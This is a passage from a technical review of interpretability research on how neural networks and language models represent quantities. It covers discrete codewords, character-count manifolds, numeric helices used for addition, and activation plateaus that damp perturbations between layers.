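| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. No group computes AND by itself, and the next layer can get OR or XOR from the same neurons by combining them differently.

The network reduces noise by averaging. A third input, when on, adds 0.1 to about three quarters of the neurons in each group and subtracts 0.25 from the rest. When x and y are also both on, the combination gives 1.4 for the neurons that gained and 0 for those that lost, an average of 1.05. In the other three cases, the combination is still 0. Real groups are finite, so the proportions are never exact and some error remains.

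Newgas estimates that the variance of this error grows as s²/d, compared with about s/√d for the random-subset construction, ignoring logarithmic factors. Using every neuron for every gate is therefore better when few inputs are on, because averaging over many more neurons outweighs the extra noise in each one. A training penalty on large weights also favours spreading each gate across many neurons. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair of inputs, the networks did not learn separate gates.

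The weights have two values, but the signals are not digital. If x falls from 1 to 0.5 while y stays at 1, the combination in the table falls from 1 to 0.7. A gate that restored levels would have kept the output at 1, at least for smaller changes. Training did not favor such a gate, since Newgas trained the networks only on inputs of 0 and 1.

The solution also broke down when about ten or more of the 100 inputs were on. Some networks then added the two inputs, outputting about 0.4·(x + y). Others left the first layer's weights near their random starting values and trained only the readout. This can work because, as Hänni and colleagues proved, a readout can compute the AND of any pair of inputs from a wide enough layer with random weights. Being able to read an AND from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

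### The dispute over 100 functions and 50 neurons

On/off inputs make it hard to tell whether a network learned discrete behavior or only inherited it from the task. A model by Braun and colleagues (2025) used continuous inputs and had 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, which were usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. Without sharing neurons, a network could compute 50 of the functions and ignore the rest. The trained network did better, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

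*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation. The model represented its inputs as overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried these past the neurons to the output. Each output therefore contained a little of the other inputs. This is equivalent to changing the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. The model's advantage grew with the size of M and vanished without it. The neurons also concentrated on the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M, so they seem to have been using the mixing.

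A year later, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half of the 100 functions, but when training raised errors to the fourth power instead, it learned all of them about equally well. Its loss was then about 1/28 of the loss from computing only half the functions.

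The power to which the loss raises each error affects whether training favours sharing neurons. Suppose a network can either ignore 50 of 100 functions, with an error of 1 on each and none on the rest, or share its neurons among all 100, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 50 for ignoring half and 64 for sharing, so training favours ignoring half. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so training favours sharing. Every power above 2 that the researchers tried produced the shared solution.

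The solution was a binary code. Each input had a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. An input's weights to the neurons in its codeword were around 0.34, and all other weights were around −0.02. Moving the activity that one input produced to the neurons of another input's codeword of the same length switched the output to the second input every time, so which neurons are active determines the output.

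The strength of the activity still matters, because the output is about 0.81 times the input when the input is positive. The network uses a digital address to route an analog value. The small negative weights push neurons outside the codeword below zero, so the ReLU sets them to 0. This resembles direction filtering. The factor of 0.81 is a compromise, because weakening the output also reduces leakage into the outputs that should be 0.

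Once the codewords are known, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the readout. A network rebuilt from the codewords and these three numbers had 1.13 times the original loss. Letting each weight take its own value reduced this to 1.05 times, so the exact sizes of the weights have a small effect.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, confirmed the importance of the error measure in 400 small networks. They first calculated how much leakage between features is unavoidable. If d neurons hold F features and a linear readout recovers each at its correct strength, the average squared leakage is at least

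(F − d) / (d·(F − 1))

For 100 features and 50 neurons, this minimum is about 0.01, so leakage is typically at least a tenth of the active feature's strength. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, while those trained on fourth powers came within 0.02 per cent of it. Random directions also come close to the minimum, so reaching it does not show that training found a clever arrangement. But the trained codes could guarantee correct detection with more features active at once than untrained codes, 42 per cent more in the narrowest networks and 18 per cent more in the widest.

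### When the task asks only what is present

*Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found a similar code in a network with a different task. The network's inputs were also continuous, but it had to output the same value for every active item, whatever the item's strength. The trained network resembled a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by switching on a few bits for each member. An item is judged to be in the set if all of its bits are on, so there is a false alarm when members of the set have switched on all the bits of an item outside it.

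Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation of the trained network. But this discrete algorithm and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's result together suggest that binary codewords can form even when the inputs are continuous. Whether the network also discards the strength depends on what the task requires.

### Two ways to recognise a name

A network with a yes-or-no task can also avoid codewords by relying on precision. In one study, the input was a first name and a last name drawn from the names of eight famous athletes, and the network had to output whether both belonged to the same athlete.

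They first built a network by hand with six neurons, each firing for four of the athletes. "Peyton Manning" activated three neurons and the mismatched "Peyton Ruth" activated only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separated them. This scheme needs two more neurons each time the number of people doubles, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 people.

A trained network with six neurons only partly used this method. Some of its neurons worked in pairs and used subtraction instead. Each first name had its own score, and the matching last name had the opposite score. For example, "Babe" might have +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" might have +2 and "Manning" −2. A correct pair adds up to 0 and activates neither neuron, but "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1 and activates one of them. Two neurons can therefore recognise any number of pairs if no name belongs to more than one pair.

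The subtraction method is a continuous computation on discrete inputs, and it depends on precise scores. If the scores are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and a threshold sits halfway to the nearest wrong sum, the tolerance for error shrinks quickly as the list grows. In the counting method, the comparable tolerance is how much one name's signal can weaken before a correct pair falls below the threshold.

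| People | Neurons for counting | Tolerated error | Neurons for subtraction | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 12 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.001 |

For a short list, subtraction is almost as robust and uses a third of the neurons, but for a long list it works only if the signals are very clean. Subtraction also discards the person's identity, which a larger network might need to look up facts about them.

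### Which results depend on on/off inputs

The case for rounding depends heavily on assuming that features are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues' staircase would turn a feature at strength 0.7 into one at strength 1, which is a correction only if 1 was the intended value. Borobia and colleagues explain why the assumption is hard to drop. When there are more features than neurons, no linear readout can recover every strength exactly, but a threshold can still determine exactly which features are on, provided that active features have some minimum strength. If features can be arbitrarily weak, there is no gap between on and off, and therefore no noise margin.

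| Network | Inputs | What is discrete | What happens to strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues (hand-built) | On/off | Signal levels | Rounded to a level |
| Newgas (trained) | On/off | The two weight values | Partly passed on |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (trained) | Continuous | Codewords | Passed on at about 81 per cent |
| Gibson (trained) | Continuous | Codewords | Removed, as the task requires |

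The two trained networks with continuous inputs are the best evidence for discrete codes, because the discreteness did not come from the inputs. They are not evidence that networks learn to restore levels between layers, because all the trained networks in the table have a single hidden layer and so had no later gates to protect from accumulated errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would develop anything like Hänni and colleagues' correction layers.

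## Do language models hold quantities as continuous values or as discrete features?

In language models trained on ordinary text, researchers have traced two quantities in unusual detail: the number of characters in a line of text and the numbers in an addition problem. They found families of overlapping features whose directions trace out a curve, even though both quantities are whole numbers and a model could give each value its own on/off feature. Researchers can therefore describe the same activations either as several discrete features or as one continuous value.

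### Counting the characters in a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a language model needs to know how many characters the line already has, but its input is tokens, not characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, does this. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only 8 are left, so the model starts a new line.

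The researchers first searched a dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found ten that followed the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Because of this overlap, two features were active for most character counts. The ranges grew wider further along the line.

They then looked at the activations directly, averaging the residual stream over many tokens for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, roughly a helix, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. The researchers call this curve a manifold, the mathematical term for a smooth shape.

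A curve in six dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar lengths, while its bends keep nearby counts distinguishable. A weighted sum of the activations also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985. But to keep 150 counts apart along a single direction, the largest strength would have to be about 150 times the gap between neighbours, and the rescaling step in each layer would squeeze the large values together. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

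This compromise causes interference. Each count's vector is similar to its neighbours' vectors, has a negative overlap with those further away, and has a weak positive overlap with those beyond them. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", a term from signal processing. They show that it also appears in the best possible low-dimensional approximation of vectors that each resemble only their neighbours.

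Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's directions at an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, within the six dimensions alone, changed whether the model broke the line.

The model counts characters by adding rough estimates from several attention heads in the first layer. Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line, but the sum of the outputs bends into the curve. Roughly, each head multiplies a number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. The second layer refines the estimate, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

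### Comparing two counts by rotation

The count is useful only when compared with the line width. Newline tokens represent the width on a similar curve, as the number of characters since the previous newline. An attention head compares the count with the width by taking the dot product of a query and a key, which is large when the vectors point the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend to the previous newline most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

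A simplified example uses a circle on which 150 characters make one full turn. Each character takes up 2.4 degrees, so a count of 42 is at 100.8 degrees and a width of 50 is at 120. A head that rotates every count forward by 19.2 degrees aligns the two, and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. For a count of 30 and a width of 50, the dot product is 0.88. The same rotation also aligns a count of 72 with a width of 80. With a one-dimensional code, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and that product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. The peak on a simple circle is broad, but the extra bends in the real curve make it narrower.

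The first of these heads gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters are left, so its output alone is ambiguous. The model has three such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and their summed output separates all the values. Ringing also creates weak false matches between counts and widths. The nonlinear softmax step in attention suppresses these matches, but the heads' outputs still vary smoothly with the number of characters left.

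In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if the first number minus the second is at least zero, so a weighted sum with one threshold can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on real text, this boundary ranks a place where the line should end above one where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the model guesses the next word wrongly, and the researchers think words of several tokens need a more complicated mechanism.

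Certain late features become active only when the next word is too long for the space left, and they raise the probability of a newline. An engineer might call this step a comparator at the end of an analog computation, although Gurnee and colleagues don't use that term.

The counting can also fail because a head attends to the wrong token. In code diffs, the string "@@" can mark a place where the count should restart. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" example, heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to "@@", which disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly strings that occur in code.

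### What each description costs

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The strengths of the ten features determine a position on the curve to within a small error. When the researchers rebuilt the 150 averages from those features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

The feature description is more complicated than the geometric one. If ten features covered the count and ten more covered the width, fully describing one attention head would take 100 interactions between features, while the geometric description takes one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

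The geometric description is harder to find because a researcher has to know which quantity to look for. The researchers first trained probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from activations, but made little progress. Some of their guesses combined position in the line and line width into one quantity, while the model represents them separately. They identified the right quantities by looking at the features. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word, they have only the feature description.

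Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. A larger dictionary did not simply divide the curve more finely, although some features did split according to line width. This suggests that the ten features were not just a product of the method, even though an autoencoder can cut a continuous circle into arbitrary pieces.

The count is not very precise. Probes trained after layer 1 had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. A quantizer with equal steps of about 17 characters would have the same error, and it would have only nine levels between 1 and 150, or about three bits, far fewer than most analog signals carry.

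On/off features could give about the same precision. If exactly two neighbouring features out of ten were active at every count, there would be nine pairs, and each would also cover about 17 characters. So the accuracy of the count doesn't show that the model needs the features' strengths. Rounding each strength to on or off and checking whether the model places line breaks less accurately would test this directly, but no one appears to have published such a test. Later layers sharpen the estimate, so strengths may matter more there.

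### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² of a probe | Variation in three dimensions |
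|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of the models held the count on a smooth curve, usually in three dimensions rather than six. Size alone did not determine which models could predict line breaks, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Holding the count was not enough either. The probe worked slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, yet that model predicted far fewer line breaks.

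These measurements are correlations. All the test lines were 150 characters wide, and in the strongest models the curve made one full turn about every 155 characters, so the length of a turn may partly reflect the test. Principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions of variation, also tends to produce a wave from any gradually changing sequence.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reported causal evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the curve's three main dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased the error in line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained a small set of extra weights to move the activations towards a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

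However, when the researchers copied the cleaned-up helix from the retrained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. If noise in the helix had caused most of the errors, replacing it should have helped much more. Copying other directions or later layers recovered much of the improvement, so training towards the helix must also have changed something outside those three dimensions. The model needs the helix for this task, but the helix alone doesn't determine its accuracy.

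Language models make the same kind of comparison in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked the larger Llama-3.1-70B for sentences of a given length that end in a given word. Three attention heads in layer 18 compared the current position with the target length. Their total output rose smoothly as the end approached, rather than jumping at the last word.

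The model used the same heads when the prompt gave no target length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts a third string of the same length, and it stores that length at the mark that closes each string. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with activations from shorter strings, the model ended the third string at about the shorter length. Lengths and positions lay on two curves that the heads aligned, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

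In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari tracked how the curve formed in a small transformer that learned to break lines at one fixed width. The curve emerged fairly suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the curve's directions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took its final form. Chaudhari describes the transition as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat except in a few directions along which it falls. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the waves had been growing long before accuracy jumped.

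### Numbers on a helix

Numbers in addition problems have a similar shape, with more turns. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation h at a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

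where C is a matrix that they fitted to each layer. The first entry places numbers along a line, and each cosine and sine places them on a circle. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The researchers added 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. With one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix.

The circles differ in how far apart they place neighbouring numbers:

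| Period | Position of 27 | Position of 28 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 36° |
| 100 | 97.2° | 100.8° | 3.6° |

An error of 5 degrees would move 27 past 28 on the largest circle, but on the smaller circles 27 would still be clearly closest to its own position. For whole numbers, the period-10 circle has only ten positions, one for each last digit. The numbers 27 and 37 share a position on each of the smaller circles but are 36 degrees apart on the largest. In engineering terms, the smaller circles have wide noise margins and few levels, as digits do.

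Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by denoising. They changed the first number in a problem such as a + b, then replaced the activation at that number with the formula's value for the original a. For comparison, they also inserted the full original activation, its nine main components, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest increase each replacement produced in GPT-J's score for the original answer.

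| Task | Full activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restored 86 per cent of the full effect and did better than the nine components, which a standard method chooses to capture as much variation as possible. Removing the straight-line term, which left only the circles, lowered the effect only slightly, from 7.21 to 6.83, so addition relies mostly on the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. In the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the nine components, which suggests that the activations contain structure that the helix misses.

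Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into scores for possible answers. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum explained the model's behaviour better than 27 principal components did. The process resembles the addition of angles in toy networks, but the researchers could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

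Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models represent numbers on circles because representing them along a straight line would be too noisy, just as people add with decimal digits rather than slide rules. They point out that decimal digits are themselves a kind of helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on. On this view, models use smooth waves for the same purpose as digits. They leave open whether models also correct errors the way the grid-cell code of Zlokapa and colleagues does.

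The circles also appear when the question is about months. According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article by the interpretability company Goodfire, Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 and turning 14 into February. It uses the same circles as for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although a circle with a period of 12 would fit months better. Goodfire's researchers could change the model's answer by moving the sum along the circles, but they had to make the circles many times stronger than normal. The test therefore shows that the circles can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they normally affect it.

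Todd and colleagues trained the same model to bring its representations closer to perfect circles on month questions, and its accuracy rose from 36 to 73 per cent. As with line breaks, copying only the sharpened circles into the original model barely raised accuracy, from 36 to 37 per cent.

### A rough size and an exact last digit

A feature-based study of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the same year described addition differently. It replaced the model's MLPs with a large dictionary of features, most of which are inactive on any given input, and traced how the features influenced one another. It found two parallel paths for 36 + 59. The approximate path leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The exact path leads from a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" to a feature for sums that end in 5.

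The model needs both paths to reach 95. One gives an estimate of about 92, and the other gives the last digit, 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to 95, and the approximate path can be wrong by almost 5 without changing the answer. Features on each path raise the scores of all the answers that fit, and 95 gets the highest total. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

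The exact path works like a table that lists the last digit of the sum for each pair of last digits. Each entry is an AND that is true only when both digits match its pair. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums, for example in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. This is good evidence that the entry affects the answer and doesn't just correlate with it.

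The table and the helix may be compatible descriptions. A feature for "ends in 6" covers one position on the period-10 circle, and a feature for "near 60" covers a stretch of the line or of the largest circle. The researchers who found the two paths consider those paths essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. They also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, which waves do not describe well, so the helix probably leaves something out. Their method, like a sparse autoencoder, would probably divide even a smooth circle into discrete features.

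### Telling a continuous value from many discrete ones

A smooth curve can pass through any set of points, so fitting one to a model's activations doesn't prove that the model holds a continuous value. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) count a value as continuous only if activations between the fitted points occur naturally and affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values should.

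Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and earlier researchers had suggested that the arc between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues applied these conditions to the circle by moving activations around it in equal steps. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was much smoother. A smooth response to a late intervention is weak evidence for a continuous value, because few layers remain that could react differently to points on and between the days.

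The arcs did not represent time either. Mentioning an hour moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases about the weather did. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

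Uncertainty between two days did not place activations in the arc between them either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation kept the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when one day was certain. So the angle acts like a discrete label and the distance like a continuous degree of confidence. This fits a mixed-signal reading better than a purely analog or purely digital one, though Gupta and colleagues don't use the term "mixed-signal".

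Weekdays are a favorable test for the discrete view because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Part of the step-like pattern came from the scores of the weekday names themselves, although a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those names. They left quantities that vary continuously for future work.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines one such quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. The researchers trained probes on a language model's activations for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 gave a working probe for 350 without further training. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly found that numbers they left out when fitting the helix fell in the expected places. Both results show that the representation changes smoothly from one value to the next. But wide, overlapping features would produce the same results, because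 a feature that is active at both 300 and 400 is usually active at 350.

The character count meets the first of Gupta and colleagues' conditions much better than weekdays do. Every whole number of characters occurs in real text, so real activations fill the curve at intervals of one character, much smaller than the typical error of 5. With an error that large, one continuous value would be nearly impossible to distinguish from 150 separate ones. It is more useful to ask whether later layers treat the ten overlapping features as a few coarse states.

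The sensitivity test for weekdays could show whether a model holds a quantity as a continuous value or as discrete features. Moving the character count steadily along its curve at an early layer would change the model's line breaks in a few jumps if the model used coarse states, or at a steady rate if it used a continuous value. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at early layers and tested whether this altered the line break, but they did not test whether the response had steps. For addition, the same test on the period-10 circle would show whether later layers use it as ten discrete digits or as a continuous angle.

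## Do language models clean up noise between layers?

According to Hänni and colleagues, a network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove interference along the way. If language models do this, a small disturbance to an activation should fade before it reaches the output. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by deliberately disturbing activations. A disturbance could fade because the network filters out directions that don't match its features, which leaves each feature's strength alone, or because it restores each feature's strength to a set level, which would make the signals digital.

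### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran short pieces of web text through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Just before the second layer, they rotated the last token's residual stream towards a random direction without changing its length, then let the rest of the model run. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

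Forty degrees is a large rotation, since it moves the vector by 68 per cent of its length. But a random disturbance is nearly perpendicular to any one feature's direction, so filtering alone could explain this result.

The same rotation also weakens the existing features. The rotated vector is the original multiplied by cos 40°, plus the disturbance, so every feature falls to 77 per cent of its strength. The output hardly changes, which is consistent with level restoration. But because all the features weaken by the same factor, the rescaling step before each attention and MLP block could compensate once the noise was gone. The experiment shows that overall strength matters little, without testing whether changing one feature relative to the others would matter.

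Heimersheim and Mendel also rotated real activations towards other real activations, and the plateau ended at a smaller angle than when they rotated them in random directions. The difference between two real activations should consist of features, so this looked like evidence that the model is more sensitive to features than to noise. Heimersheim became less confident in this interpretation after follow-up work, because effects of the random baseline may explain most of the difference between the angles.

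Combining plausible features doesn't seem to be enough to produce a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up features from a sparse autoencoder. Choosing features with realistic strengths and overlaps made these activations behave more like real ones in a sensitivity test, but they still lacked the plateaus that real activations have. If the model cleaned each feature separately, any sensible combination should have a plateau. So either the model cleans up whole combinations, or the autoencoder's features differ from the ones the model uses.

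### Sharp boundaries between regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between two real activations. They replaced the activation at the last token with A + α(B − A), where A and B are the activations of two prompts after the first layer, and tried 50 values of α from 0 to 1.

Qwen2-0.5B, a small open-weight model, continues "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet". When the prompt ends in "in" instead of "very", the model continues it with "a". Between these two prompts, the final activation stayed close to its starting value for a while, jumped, and then stayed close to its end value. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final activation changed at an almost constant rate, so they think both prompts lie in the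 same region.

They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In untrained models the change was nearly constant. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. A steeper average could mean only that more pairs had a jump, so they also mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space in OLMo-7B. The borders between regions narrowed during training, and some regions seemed to split. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

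Neuron activation patterns divide the space much more finely than these regions do. In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines a small region, called a polytope, within which the network is exactly linear. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gated neurons in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had a different sign at B than at A. Usually hundreds or thousands did, while the output crossed only one boundary. The true number of crossings is higher, because the count covers one layer and compares only the two ends of the path.

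A Boolean description that treats each neuron as a gate would therefore include a great many switches that have no visible effect on their own. A Boolean description of larger units may still be possible, since thousands of transistors on a digital chip may also switch to change one result.

The regions may mostly reflect which token the model has just read. Among the random pairs, those with the most even change consistently ended in the same token, and those with the steepest jumps ended in different ones. After only one layer, an activation probably still contains mostly information about its own token, and no token lies halfway between "very" and "in". The jump could then occur because text is made of discrete tokens, rather than because the model has a general method for cleaning up signals. Starting after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B made the jump smoother, but it was still clear.

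Even a perfectly sharp jump could come from either level restoration or a filter with thresholds. At α = 0.2, features that only A has are at 80 per cent of their strength, and features that only B has are at 20 per cent. Level restoration would return A's features to 100 per cent and B's to 0. A filter would remove B's weak features and leave A's at 80 per cent, but the model's rescaling step could then raise A's again.

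### The MLPs make the plateaus

Later experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, traced the plateaus to the MLPs. The researchers moved between pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The plateaus disappeared when they held every MLP output at its average over the whole path, but hardly changed when they did the same to the attention outputs.

They also tested a version of GPT-2 without the rescaling step, and its curves were almost the same. This weakens the explanation that a filter and rescaling together imitate level restoration, but doesn't refute it, because the version began as an ordinary GPT-2 and its MLPs may have learned to do the rescaling when researchers retrained it.

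Plateaus form over multiple layers. The flat parts became flatter and the jump steeper with each layer, and the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement mattered most. In every layer, the MLP was most sensitive to small changes near the boundary, where more neurons switched on or off than elsewhere on the path.

These small effects multiply across layers. Suppose each layer shrinks differences by 5 per cent on the flat parts and stretches them by 10 per cent near the boundary. After 35 layers, differences on the flat parts are a sixth of their original size, while those near the boundary are 28 times as large. A language model seems to get its steep curve from many stages whose gain is only slightly above 1, whereas a logic gate gets one from a single stage with high gain.

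In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) calculated how each part of a language model responds to tiny changes. They found instead that attention and MLPs expand disturbances, while rescaling and the residual connection counteract the expansion. The two findings could both be correct if MLPs expand some disturbances and shrink others, as any restoring circuit must do on either side of its threshold. But the GPT-2 model without rescaling still had plateaus, which is hard to reconcile with rescaling being a main source of stability.

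Rounding in the computer's number format also produces plateaus and jumps, but on a much finer scale. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of Llama-3.1-8B in steps far smaller than the gaps between the numbers that the format can store. Most steps had no effect and a few caused sudden jumps, because a tiny change either vanishes in rounding or survives it and grows. This happened with changes of around one part in ten billion or less. The plateaus in GPT-2 extend over tens of degrees and appear only with training, so rounding can't explain them.

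### Plateaus without superposition

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of the theory of computation in superposition, but finding them does not confirm the theory. Another researcher, commenting on their post, argued that any well-trained model should have plateaus. Suppose a prompt contains five worked examples before an exam question. Replacing them with five others changes the model's activations slightly, but the correct answer stays the same. To answer correctly, a model must therefore be insensitive to small changes around real activations, but it doesn't need to be insensitive around random vectors. And if the model reads information along particular directions, most random disturbances will barely affect the information it reads, with or without superposition.

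Heimersheim replied that this explains why a good model should be insensitive to the disturbance, but not what makes it insensitive. For instance, the disturbance might survive through the whole model and disappear only when the last step turns scores into probabilities. But the difference between real and random activations had vanished when he disturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, so the layers in between must do something to the disturbance. He concluded that explaining the results still requires some form of error correction, but agreed that it might not be the form that the theory of superposition describes.

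Training could also favour error correction for a reason unrelated to interference. *Simple versus Short*, a theoretical forum post, considers a machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program. The post shows that Bayesian learning, which weighs how well a program fits the data against its complexity, treats a symbol as adding less complexity if the program still works when that symbol is misread. Bayesian learning can therefore favour a program that corrects errors over an equally long and accurate one that doesn't. Nobody knows whether neural network training does the same.

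### Are feature directions special?

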